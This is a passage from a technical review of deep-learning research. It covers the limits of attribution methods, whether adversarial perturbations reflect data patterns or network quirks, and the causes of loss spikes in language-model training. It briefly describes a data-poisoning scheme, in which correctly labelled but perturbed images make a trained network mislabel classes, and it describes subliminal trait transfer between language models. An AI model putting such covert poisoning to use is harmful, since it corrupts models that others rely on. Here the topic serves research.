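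With a single input, completeness fixes the score. Take a baseline of 0, an actual value of 1, and two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x²

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so the input receives a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −2, so a slight increase in x raises f and lowers g. If x were an applicant's income and the output the chance of a loan, a slightly higher income would improve the applicant's chance under f and reduce it under g, even though income has the same score in both.

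The theorem generalises this. However a flexible model behaves near an input, its behaviour further away can be adjusted to produce any score. Without further assumptions about the model, using the score to tell two kinds of nearby behaviour apart is no more reliable than guessing. A score of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, either.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on individual pixels.

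For small enough changes to the input, the gradient provably gives the right answer. For larger ones, the reliable method is to make the change and run the model. For example, if a model's output can't change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs can test whether the model responds to ten pixels covered by a watermark. They will detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in those pixels alters the output by over 1%, and will raise no false alarms.

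Despite these results, the scores can still be a reasonable way to divide credit, but an input's share of the credit does not predict what changing that input would do. For min(x₁ + x₂, 1), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit, which is reasonable even though changing either one slightly has no effect.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated. Equally good models can differ in which of the correlated features they rely on more, so a ranking that stays the same for all the models must be wrong about some of them. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so an attribution map of one network is poor evidence about another, even if both have the same design and training data.

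### Newer methods and language models

For language models, the usual tests remove tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses two such tests, called disruption and recovery. The disruption test sets the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero. If the scores are accurate, the probability of the correct next token should drop. The recovery test sets all the other embeddings to zero instead, and that probability should not fall much.

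The recovery and disruption tests can favour different methods. If either of two words is enough for the answer, a method that selects only one of them passes the recovery test, because keeping that word preserves the answer, but fails the disruption test, because the other word remains when it is removed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compared methods more fairly by having each keep the same expected amount of the input. Some methods were still better at finding a small set of sufficient tokens, and others at covering all the evidence.

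The objection about masked images also applies to text, because a row of zeros does not represent a word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input and if the changed input is of a kind the model can handle. Gradients fail the first requirement. Most removal methods fail the second, but masking meets it if the model was trained on masked text.

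Recent methods improve on older ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the prompt's influence on an output both directly and through the text the model has already generated. On two question-answering datasets, the method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's internal components instead of its input. The method uses gradient descent to learn a single ranking of the components, so that keeping only the top-ranked ones preserves the model's behaviour however many are kept. It gives the other components the values they would have had on a contrasting input, instead of blanking them out. On a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

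Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem about complete and linear methods does not apply to their method, because their method learns a ranking and directly optimises the quantity of interest. The method also uses one ranking for every example in a task, so the ranking can't easily pass on the answer to each example, as a separate mask for each image can. But the method trains on nearly the same quantity the benchmark measures. A high score shows that the chosen components are enough to preserve the behaviour, though other sets might be enough too.

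The most direct tests plant a shortcut so that researchers know what the network uses. *Hide and Seek* (2026) made a shortcut more and more common in training, which made classifiers rely less on the real content of the images. Its method's scores for real content fell accordingly, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Scores from three versions of an older method did not reliably follow the change.

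*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that use both images and text. Its method flagged every prediction driven by an image shortcut and 74% of those driven by a text shortcut, with no false alarms, although each group had at most 15 examples. Planted shortcuts are usually conspicuous, so a method that finds them may still miss a faint pattern nobody thought to look for.

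### Matching the measurement to the question

Many disagreements between attribution methods come from using an answer to one question as the answer to another.

| Question | Suitable measurement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Would a tiny change to this input alter the output? | Input gradient | Larger changes may have a different effect |
| Would a particular larger change alter the output? | Make the change and run the network | The changed input may be unlike the training data |
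| Which part of this input is enough by itself? | Sufficient input subset | Many different subsets may be enough |
| How should credit be divided, compared with a baseline? | Integrated gradients or SHAP | The shares do not predict the effect of a change |
| Do these pixels contain information about the label? | Train a new network on them | The choice of pixels may reveal the label |
| How much does accuracy depend on one kind of cue? | Suppress that cue in every test image | The change may damage other cues |

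None of these measurements tests whether a network reasons as a person does. If a map highlights a dog, the network may be relying on the dog's outline, its fur or a pattern too faint for people to see. The map can't distinguish these cues because it shows only location, and all three are in the same place.

Adversarially trained networks are the hardest case because their gradients are easy to read and, as measured by DiffROAR, fairly good at marking useful pixels. According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the prevailing explanation is that these networks learn features closer to those that human vision uses.

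*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a narrower explanation. It compared networks' gradients with separate estimates of the direction in which an image would become more typical of the dataset. The match was best for moderately robust networks and worse for those with very little or too much robustness. On this account, a gradient looks like an object when the network ignores changes that would make a picture unrealistic, so that mostly realistic changes affect its output. This could be true even of a network that recognises objects quite differently from people.

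Carter and colleagues also ran backward selection on an adversarially trained network. It too classified sparse sets of pixels with at least 99% confidence, although people could see no object in them.

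## Whether adversarial changes exploit the data or the model

A set of pixels that is enough for one network to reach its answer is often not enough for another, so a pattern that determines an answer may be a feature of the data or specific to one trained network. The same two explanations are possible for adversarial perturbations. If a perturbation towards "frog" adds a pattern that real frogs have, other networks trained on similar photographs should respond to it too, and a new network that learns the pattern should recognise real frogs. If the perturbation exploits a quirk of one network's weights, it should not fool other networks or help a new one recognise frogs.

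The two tests need not agree, so there are four possible results:

| Fools other networks | Teaches a new network to classify ordinary images | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A pattern in the data that many networks learn |
| Yes | No | A quirk that many networks share |
| No | Yes | A pattern in the data that few networks learn |
| No | No | A quirk of one network |

### Perturbations that fool only one network

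The ordinary PGD perturbations in the 2019 experiments passed both tests. Three months later, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, described perturbations that fail both. The attack targets one ResNet-18, called f, while ten others with different random starting weights act as a check. It changes the image to lower this sum:

L(f, x, target label) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

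Lowering the loss for the target label pushes f towards the wrong answer. Lowering the average keeps the other ten networks on the right answer, which cancels any change that would push all the networks the same way. The remaining change mostly affects f.

Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a ResNet-18 that was not among the ten, and repeated the fixed-label experiment, in which every dog image is labeled "frog".

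| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Correct on real images after training on the perturbed set | Follows the visible content instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, limit on total length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on total length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

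These results rule out the claim that every adversarial perturbation contains a useful pattern. However, the attack itself partly causes the low scores after retraining. To keep the ten networks' predictions correct, it strengthens patterns of the image's original class, and the new network then learns to connect those patterns with the wrong label. Random labels largely avoid this problem because the original class no longer predicts the label. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with random labels, training on Nakkiran's kind of perturbation gave 11.3% accuracy, close to the 10% expected by chance, while training on ordinary perturbations gave 62.0%.

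Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contains no fragile patterns to learn. Each image in the toy dataset is entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier withstands shifts of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01. It was still robust after one pass through the training data. Nakkiran's explanation is that fitting a few wrong labels forces the network's output to change steeply over short distances.

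In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that both kinds of perturbation exist. Their point was that removing bugs will not make a network robust while it still relies on useful but fragile patterns. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone causes them.

They were less convincing on whether ordinary perturbations contain only a trace of the target class. They argued that a network given only a trace would mostly follow the visible content of the fixed-label set, whereas theirs was right more often than it followed the visible content. But when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a limit on how much each pixel could change, the network followed the visible content 40.4% of the time and was right only 23.7% of the time. Whether a new network mostly follows the perturbations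 or the visible content therefore depends on the details of the attack and the training.

### How a perturbation can teach

Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that training on perturbed images is a form of distillation, in which a new network copies what an old one has learned. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own explanation, because a copied feature improves accuracy on real photographs only if it is useful for classifying them.

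Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out where the information comes from in a simple case. They studied a network with one hidden layer and two labels, +1 and −1, whose training images are nearly at right angles to one another. The best perturbation towards the label +1 is then proportional to a weighted sum of the training images:

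λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + …

where xₖ is an image, yₖ its label and λₖ a positive weight. Suppose there are 100 images, and each contains a class pattern of length 1, with the sign of its label, plus individual details of length 30. With equal weights, the class patterns add up to a length of 100. The details point in different directions, so they add up to only 300. The class pattern is a thirtieth as long as the details in any one image, but a third as long in the perturbation.

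Kumano and colleagues prove that a new network can learn to classify natural images from such perturbations, even when the perturbations are added to random noise. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* extends the theory to wide two-layer networks and any data distribution. In both results, the class pattern could still be meaningful to people, such as the average shape of a frog at very low contrast.

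Nakkiran noticed that the 2019 experiment implies a way to sabotage training. Suppose someone perturbs every dog image towards "frog" but keeps the correct label, "dog", and does the same for the other classes. A network trained on these images would learn to call real frogs dogs. By the 2019 figures, it would mislabel images this way 43.7% of the time, although every training label is correct and every training image looks normal.

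### Networks trained without labels

All the networks so far learned by predicting labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tried three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust sets from the 2019 procedure, then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activity and calculated

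relative usefulness = accuracy after training on the rebuilt images / accuracy after training on the original images

On CIFAR-10, the lowest value across the three methods and ordinary training was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

The comparison puts the non-robust set at a disadvantage because most of its images look like one class but are labelled as another. Nothing in training without labels favours a faint pattern over the visible picture, so the linear classifier has to predict the labels from activity that mostly reflects the picture. The low score shows that these methods do not pick up the faint patterns, but photographs may still contain them.

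Another of their experiments avoids this problem because it uses ordinary training images. Perturbations transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. So not every network that learns from these photographs comes to depend on the same fragile patterns. Engstrom and colleagues had already noted that some architectures might never learn them.

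### Fragile parts of recognisable things

Non-robust features might not be as strange as they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small pieces of things people recognise, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Such a piece is easy to disturb and looks meaningless on its own, but it is there because the picture contains a dog.

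To test this, they trained a network on a random-label set, which should have taught it only fragile patterns. They then tested it on images rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks, which should contain only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been at chance, but it was 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24% to 31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11%.

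They repeated the test with a fixed-label set, in case some visible information had leaked into the random-label one. Accuracy was only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 but still 22% to 24% on the ImageNet images. The ImageNet result is fairly good evidence of a connection if the rebuilt images are free of separate fragile patterns.

Springer and colleagues also predicted that robust features would be more similar across networks, since networks that rely on fragments can recognize the same dog from different ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of test images rebuilt from another ordinary network's features, compared with 79.9% of those rebuilt from a slightly robust network's. Perturbations computed on slightly robust networks transferred better to networks of other designs, especially when the attack targeted a particular wrong label.

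*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) confirmed the effect on transfer with 36 ImageNet architectures. Perturbations from ordinary networks left other ordinary networks with 32.9% accuracy, while perturbations from adversarially trained networks left them with 26.6%. Adversarially trained targets had 48.1% accuracy on perturbations from ordinary networks and 13.2% on those from adversarially trained ones. The perturbations were fairly large, up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Even so, the results are evidence against treating transfer as a sign of non-robust features in particular, because the networks that rely least on those features produced the perturbations that transferred best.

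### Scoring each perturbation

Nakkiran's attack shows that quirks exist, but it was designed to find them. Crawford and colleagues wanted to know how often an ordinary attack uses one. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' outputs. Their score for a perturbation is

(distance between the average outputs for the original and perturbed images) / (typical distance between the average outputs for ordinary images of the two classes)

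The two classes are the original one and the attacker's target. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If ordinary cats and dogs are typically 0.8 apart, and a perturbation from "cat" to "dog" moves the average output by 0.04, the score is 0.05. The other networks' outputs have hardly changed, so the perturbation probably exploits a quirk. A score of 1 means that the perturbation moves their average output as far as the typical distance between real cats and real dogs.

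They checked this reasoning with a test that does not involve other networks. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, which encourages a network to rely on patterns that survive such changes. They then applied the same changes to perturbed test images. Of the images perturbed by an ordinary PGD attack, 95.1% kept the attacker's label. Of those perturbed by an attack of Nakkiran's kind, only 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the true label. Perturbations that affect a single network are therefore easily disrupted even on that network, while ordinary ones behave more like natural content.

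The mix of perturbations changed with the strength of the attack. The table shows the share of successful attacks that scored low (under 0.1) for two ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

| Largest change to a colour value | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: low scores | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: low scores |
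|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks on the ordinary network mostly exploited quirks, and strong ones hardly ever did. With adversarial training, this shift happened at much larger perturbations. Low scores made up 42.8% of successful attacks at 5/255, 24.5% at 16/255 and 3.5% at 32/255. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a quirk often takes a smaller change than exploiting a useful pattern, but that gradients lead towards useful patterns when the attacker can make larger changes. Quirks can still be exploited at 8/255, since Nakkiran's attack succeeded 98.6% of the time at that size.

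### What sharpness-aware training removes

SAM looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little:

min over weights w of [ max over small shifts e of L(w + e) ]

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, except that it applies the worst-case change to the weights instead of the image. Earlier researchers had found that SAM makes networks slightly more robust and had suggested that it does so by favouring robust features.

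The table suggests another explanation. If every wrong answer at 1/255 counts as a successful attack, low-scoring perturbations fooled the ordinary network on roughly 22% of images and the SAM network on 6%. Higher-scoring ones fooled the ordinary network on 12% and the SAM network on 15%, so the whole improvement came from fewer quirks. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, SAM cut the share of low scores at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%.

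Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest change that could fool a network when the gradients came only from the other four. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.013 per colour value for both the ordinary and the SAM network, and 0.051 for an adversarially trained one. SAM therefore left the useful patterns as fragile as before. In the examples they plotted, low-scoring perturbations sat in narrow dips, where a slight further change to the image sharply raised the loss for the attacker's label. This would explain why cropping or recolouring so often restored the right answer. It also suggests that keeping the loss flat around the weights smooths out some of the dips around images.

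### The "robust" training set

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the 2019 robust set, on which ordinary training had produced a fairly robust network, and tested networks with stronger attacks. With changes of up to 8/255, an adversarially trained network kept 61.6% accuracy, but a network with ordinary training on the robust set kept only 2.0%.

Attack size explains much of the contrast with the 2019 results. Shifting all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 1.7, while the strongest attack in the 2019 table moved it 0.5. The robust set does protect against weak attacks. At 3/255, the network trained on it kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the original images and 83.2% for the adversarially trained one.

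Li and colleagues also found that the set gives little protection against a stronger attack, and they took this as a sign that some of the vulnerability lies in the model. If that were because ordinary training on robust features still leaves quirks, most successful attacks should have had low scores, but at 8/255 only 9.6% scored under 0.1. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned fragile patterns again. As a further check, they used the network to rebuild the images once more, and the results looked like their random starting images, as the images in the non-robust set do.

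Their explanation draws on Springer and colleagues' idea that a robust feature may consist of many fragile parts. If so, an image that contains the feature also contains the parts, and ordinary training can use a few parts without the whole, so changing the data cannot fully replace adversarial training. The explanation also weakens Springer and colleagues' own test, which relied on the assumption that images rebuilt in this way contain only robust features.

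### An experiment for large models

A single network can have both weaknesses, so the two accounts are compatible. They still differ on why some perturbations fool many networks, and a high value of Crawford and colleagues' score does not settle the question. The networks may store overlapping features in nearly the same arrangement, as some of Stevinson and colleagues' small networks did, and the score would count that shared arrangement as a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues also warn that the score may not work where separate training runs produce very different networks.

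Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show how little transfer requires. Take two networks that compute the same function but whose internal activity differs by a random rotation. Any change to the input affects both equally, whatever the reason it works. The best change to one network's internal activity, applied to the other, has an average effect of zero and a typical size of about

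√(2 / (πH))

of the original effect, where H is the number of internal dimensions. For 512 dimensions, that is 3.5%. Their experiments with ten ResNet-18s, and with language models, showed the same contrast between changes to the input and changes to internal activity. Transfer between inputs is therefore evidence that two models respond alike, and only the retraining test connects the response to the data.

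Retraining can also mislead in large models. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a language model with some trait, such as a favourite colour, writes unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, and a second model trained on that text picks up the trait. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), this requires the two models to share their starting weights. A perturbation could teach a new model in the same way, through a quirk that both models inherited from those weights.

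An experiment that separates the explanations would therefore need to vary the starting weights:

1. Train several large models from different starting weights and on separate samples of the same kind of data.
2. Attack one of them through its input, and sort the perturbations by whether they fool the others.
3. Build a fixed-label training set from each group of perturbations.
4. Train new models on each set, some from the attacked model's starting weights and some from fresh ones, and test them on ordinary data.

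If perturbations that transfer between models carry patterns in the data, training on them should also help the models with fresh starting weights handle ordinary data. If they exploit a quirk the models share, they should fool those models, but training on them should help little with ordinary data. Training on perturbations that exploit a quirk of the attacked model alone should help, at most, the models that began from its starting weights.

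Fine-tuning copies of one existing model would cost far less than training several large models from scratch. But the copies would all start from the same weights, so a quirk of the original model could pass both tests.

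## Whether particular words and passages drive language-model training

A passage may change a language model's weights a lot because of its words, or because of the state of the weights and the optimiser when the model trains on it. (The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, such as gradient descent or Adam.) Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the text and changing the model or the optimiser, or by replacing the text with something meaningless.

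### Rare words and Adam

A few words make up much of any text, and many rare words make up the rest. By a common approximation called Zipf's law, the *k*th most common word is 1/*k* as frequent as the most common one. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that followed this law exactly, each token outside the top 100 would make up less than 0.1% of the text, but together those tokens would make up more than half of it.

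Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained a small GPT-2 and sorted its tokens by frequency into ten groups, each making up about a tenth of the text. SGD hardly reduced the loss on the rarest groups, while Adam reduced it on every group.

They explain the difference with a deliberately oversimplified model. Suppose each word has one weight w of its own, with a loss of ½w², and the average loss counts each word by its frequency π. The word's frequency is then the curvature of the loss, so a step of gradient descent multiplies w by

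1 − ηπ

If one word has a frequency of 10% and another has a frequency of 0.01%, a step size of 10 eliminates the common word's error in a single step. The rare word's error shrinks by 0.1% per step, so 37% of it remains after 1,000 steps. The step size cannot be much larger, because above 2/0.1 = 20 the common word's error would grow at every step.

Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, which cancels the factor π. The cancellation is easiest to see in sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam. Sign descent moves every weight downhill by the same fixed amount, so both words' errors shrink at the same speed.

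Words in a real model are not separate problems, but the output layer comes close to treating them that way. It has a separate vector of weights for each token. For one prediction, the gradient for token k's vector is

(pₖ − yₖ) × h

where pₖ is the model's probability for the token, yₖ is 1 if the token is the right answer and 0 otherwise, and h is the network's last internal activity. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands, pₖ is close to 0 almost everywhere that k is the wrong answer. A rare token's weights therefore get a strong push only in the few places where the token occurs.

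The curvature for the same weights is proportional to pₖ(1 − pₖ). Once the model starts to predict the token in the right places, most of the curvature comes from those places too. The gradient and curvature are then both smaller for rarer tokens, so Adam, which divides by the size of the gradient, takes larger steps where the loss is flatter.

Kunstner and colleagues also prove how quickly the loss falls when each word has a single context of its own. With very small steps of gradient descent, the loss on a word with frequency π falls as 1/(πt) with time t, so a word that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. With sign descent, the loss falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on frequency. They acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent.

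### The same pattern without words

Kunstner and colleagues reproduced the pattern with images, which suggests that the meaning of rare words isn't what makes them slow to learn. They took MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes, and added roughly 10,000 new classes of five images each. They made the new classes by copying existing digits and drawing a small barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned the original classes but made almost no progress on the rare ones, which were half of the data, while Adam made progress on both. On the original digits, both methods brought the loss down to zero.

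The result was the same for photographs. SGD and Adam trained both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer about equally well on ImageNet classes of equal size. When the researchers removed images so that the class sizes followed Zipf's law, SGD did worse than Adam on the rare classes.

Their most extreme control trained a linear model on random inputs with labels unrelated to them. The model could only memorise the examples, and gradient descent was still slower on the rare labels. So gradient descent's slowness on rare words can be explained without reference to their meaning. Rarity does not always slow gradient descent, however. It fitted all the classes quickly when every example was nearly at right angles to every other.

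The gap also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so it can't be due only to small random batches seldom containing rare words. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD, as expected if low frequency causes the gap.

Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that word frequency is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and opposing signals could also contribute. But the word-frequency explanation only requires some words to be rare, without the conflicting labels that opposing signals need.

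### Repeated text and loss spikes

Some training runs have loss spikes, in which the loss suddenly jumps. Most spikes subside within a few steps, but a bad one can ruin a run that has already cost a lot of money. An obvious possible cause is the text the model was trained on just before the spike.

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, found some evidence for this suspicion. Many of the batches on which an earlier OLMo model had spiked contained long runs of the same short sequence. For OLMo 2, they removed every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more. They also masked any such runs found in a batch during training, so that they didn't count toward the loss. In a direct comparison, this masking removed many but not all of the spikes in the size of the gradient. It did not affect the gradient's slow growth over the whole run, which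 had accompanied increasingly frequent spikes.

However, repetition did not reliably set off spikes. A sequence that set off a spike in a large model might not do so in a smaller one trained on the same data, or after the data was reshuffled. The same sequence also appeared in batches with no spike.

Another of their experiments changed the model instead of the text. They made a test run spike early, mainly by raising the step size to its full value faster than usual, and then changed how they chose the random starting weights. This eliminated the loss spikes and cut the share of steps with an extreme gradient from 0.40% to 0.03%. Repetitive text may be a common trigger, but whether it causes a spike depends on the model.

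### One word that cost 610

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) examined brief loss spikes token by token. They trained small models with step sizes well above normal, which makes spikes frequent. During a spike, a few tokens had losses above 100 and accounted for most of the increase. Leaving as little as 0.2% of tokens out of the loss removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well overall.

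The worst prediction in one of these spikes came in a sentence about the commemoration of a war. The text ended in "Command", and the next token was "ery", to make "Commandery". The model gave the unrelated token "ible" a logit of 782, and its loss on "ery" was 610. Guessing uniformly among all 50,260 tokens would have given a loss of about 11.

The word "Commandery" is unremarkable, and small changes to the text removed the extreme prediction. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on "ery" fell to 12.7 and the largest logit to 95. Changing tokens elsewhere in the passage, or inserting a blank space, often removed it too. The researchers found no pattern in which changes helped, so a filter based on such changes would be hard to design.

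They then tried discarding every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent level, restoring the optimiser to an earlier state each time. The spikes came back a few steps later, on other batches.

A small change to the network did prevent the spikes. Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activity passing through them, and many models also learn a multiplier for each unit in these layers. The models in this experiment had no multipliers. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models, using the same random seed and settings within each pair, and added multipliers to one model in each pair. All five models without multipliers spiked, while the five with them trained smoothly. This is strong evidence that the text alone did not cause the spikes, although it comes from small models trained with unusually large steps.

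Spikes do not need text in the first place. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced them with Adam on the loss ½x², where x is a single weight. Adam divides each step by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients. As x approaches the minimum, its gradients shrink and so does the average, which makes the effective step longer and longer. With Adam's usual momentum setting of 0.9, the effective step becomes unstable when it reaches

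2 × (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 38

and the loss spiked at about that value whatever step size they had chosen. Because the average responds slowly, it can go on falling after the gradients have begun to grow again, so the step stays too long for a while and the loss shoots up. Making the average respond faster reduced the spikes. Bai and colleagues report that the same mechanism operates in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

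### Replaying the same batches

A more direct test is to give the same text to models in different states. The team that trained PaLM, a large Google model, did this by starting from a different checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and replaying the batches that had surrounded the spikes. According to Chen and colleagues, the spikes did not recur.

The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, ran a similar test on a much larger scale when it trained a family of six open language models. Two pairs of these models trained on the same batches in the same order. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation.

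| Models that read the same batches | Spikes in the smaller model | Spikes in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights | 225 | 30 |
| 7 billion and 32 billion weights | 403 | 100 |

The spike counts within each pair differ by factors of about seven and four, but they should be similar if the text determines when a model spikes. Model size may not explain the difference, because the 36-billion-parameter model has a different design, in which only about an eighth of the weights are active for each token, and the 32-billion-parameter model trained with half the step size of the other model in its pair. The counts also don't show whether the larger models spiked on some of the same batches as the smaller ones.

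The team looked more closely at a single stretch of text while training its largest model, which had 375 billion weights. Near step 199,555 the model's loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the team restarted it from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Six of the restarted runs got as far as step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. The team then went back further, to step 196,000, and the model got through those steps without a spike, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. At one point the training program restarted the model from the same checkpoint more than forty times before the team again went further back.

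Assuming that each replay used the same batches, these restarts show that the model's state matters, since the same text was harmless to a model whose earlier training had gone slightly differently. They are weaker evidence that the text matters, because a model already close to a spike at step 199,500 might have one about forty steps later on any text. Restarting from that checkpoint with the batches in a different order would test this.

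A passage's effect can depend on when in training the model sees it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) followed a small network as it learned facts about animals and plants. It learned to tell animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Early on, training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. Later it hurt, because the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the switch from helping to hurting. Lee and colleagues report that the influence of some tokens in language models, such as those that mark the boundaries of a passage, also changes abruptly during training.

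### Rounding errors and late divergence

Some runs fail more slowly, which Chen and colleagues call a time bomb. The loss falls normally for most of the run, then begins to rise and never recovers. These failures also occurred in networks with the normalisation-layer multipliers that prevented brief spikes. No particular passage seems to trigger them. Chen and colleagues propose that they are caused by rounding error in the output layer, starting with the Adam optimiser.

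Adding the same number to every logit does not change a model's predictions, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Gradient descent does not tend to move the average logit, because the gradients for the logits add up to 0. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is correct, the gradients are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adam rescales each token's gradient separately, so the total is no longer 0. Sign descent, which also rescales each gradient separately, would raise the first logit by one step and lower the other two by one step each, so the average would fall by a third of a step. Over a long training run, the average logit can drift far.

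The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but most large models do much of their arithmetic in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.6 and 1.6. The first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second, and BF16 represents both logits well. If every logit drifts up by 500, they become 502.6 and 501.6. BF16 can store only even numbers in that range, so both round to 502 and the model treats the two tokens as equally likely.

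To test this account, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, far more text than is usual for that size, and varied only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored and computed the layer in BF16 failed first, and those that stored it in a 32-bit format but computed it in BF16 failed later. Models that used 32 bits for both stayed stable in all five runs, although their logits grew as well. In the failing runs, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before the loss rose. Three different methods of stopping logit growth all kept the rounding error small and prevented the failure.

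One remedy was to train the output layer with SGD and keep Adam for the rest of the network. According to Kunstner and colleagues, Adam's rescaling lets a model learn rare words at a reasonable speed, but Chen and colleagues argue that it also causes the drift. SGD worked well in the output layer only with its own step size and a momentum of 0.99, which lets small, steady gradients build up over many steps. With those settings, it reached a final loss competitive with Adam's. Rare words may therefore need larger steps than plain gradient descent gives them, but Adam is not the only way to provide those steps.

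The training text contributes indirectly to these late failures. Adam rescales updates for common and rare tokens by very different amounts, so the drift depends on how often each token occurs across the whole training set. These frequencies are a general property of language, so filtering out individual passages would change them little.

### Uncertain tokens in reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, many models go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and training makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely and those in the incorrect ones less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same credit or blame, whether it is part of a decisive step or just a comma.

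Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, asked which tokens this training needs. They sorted positions in the text by token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

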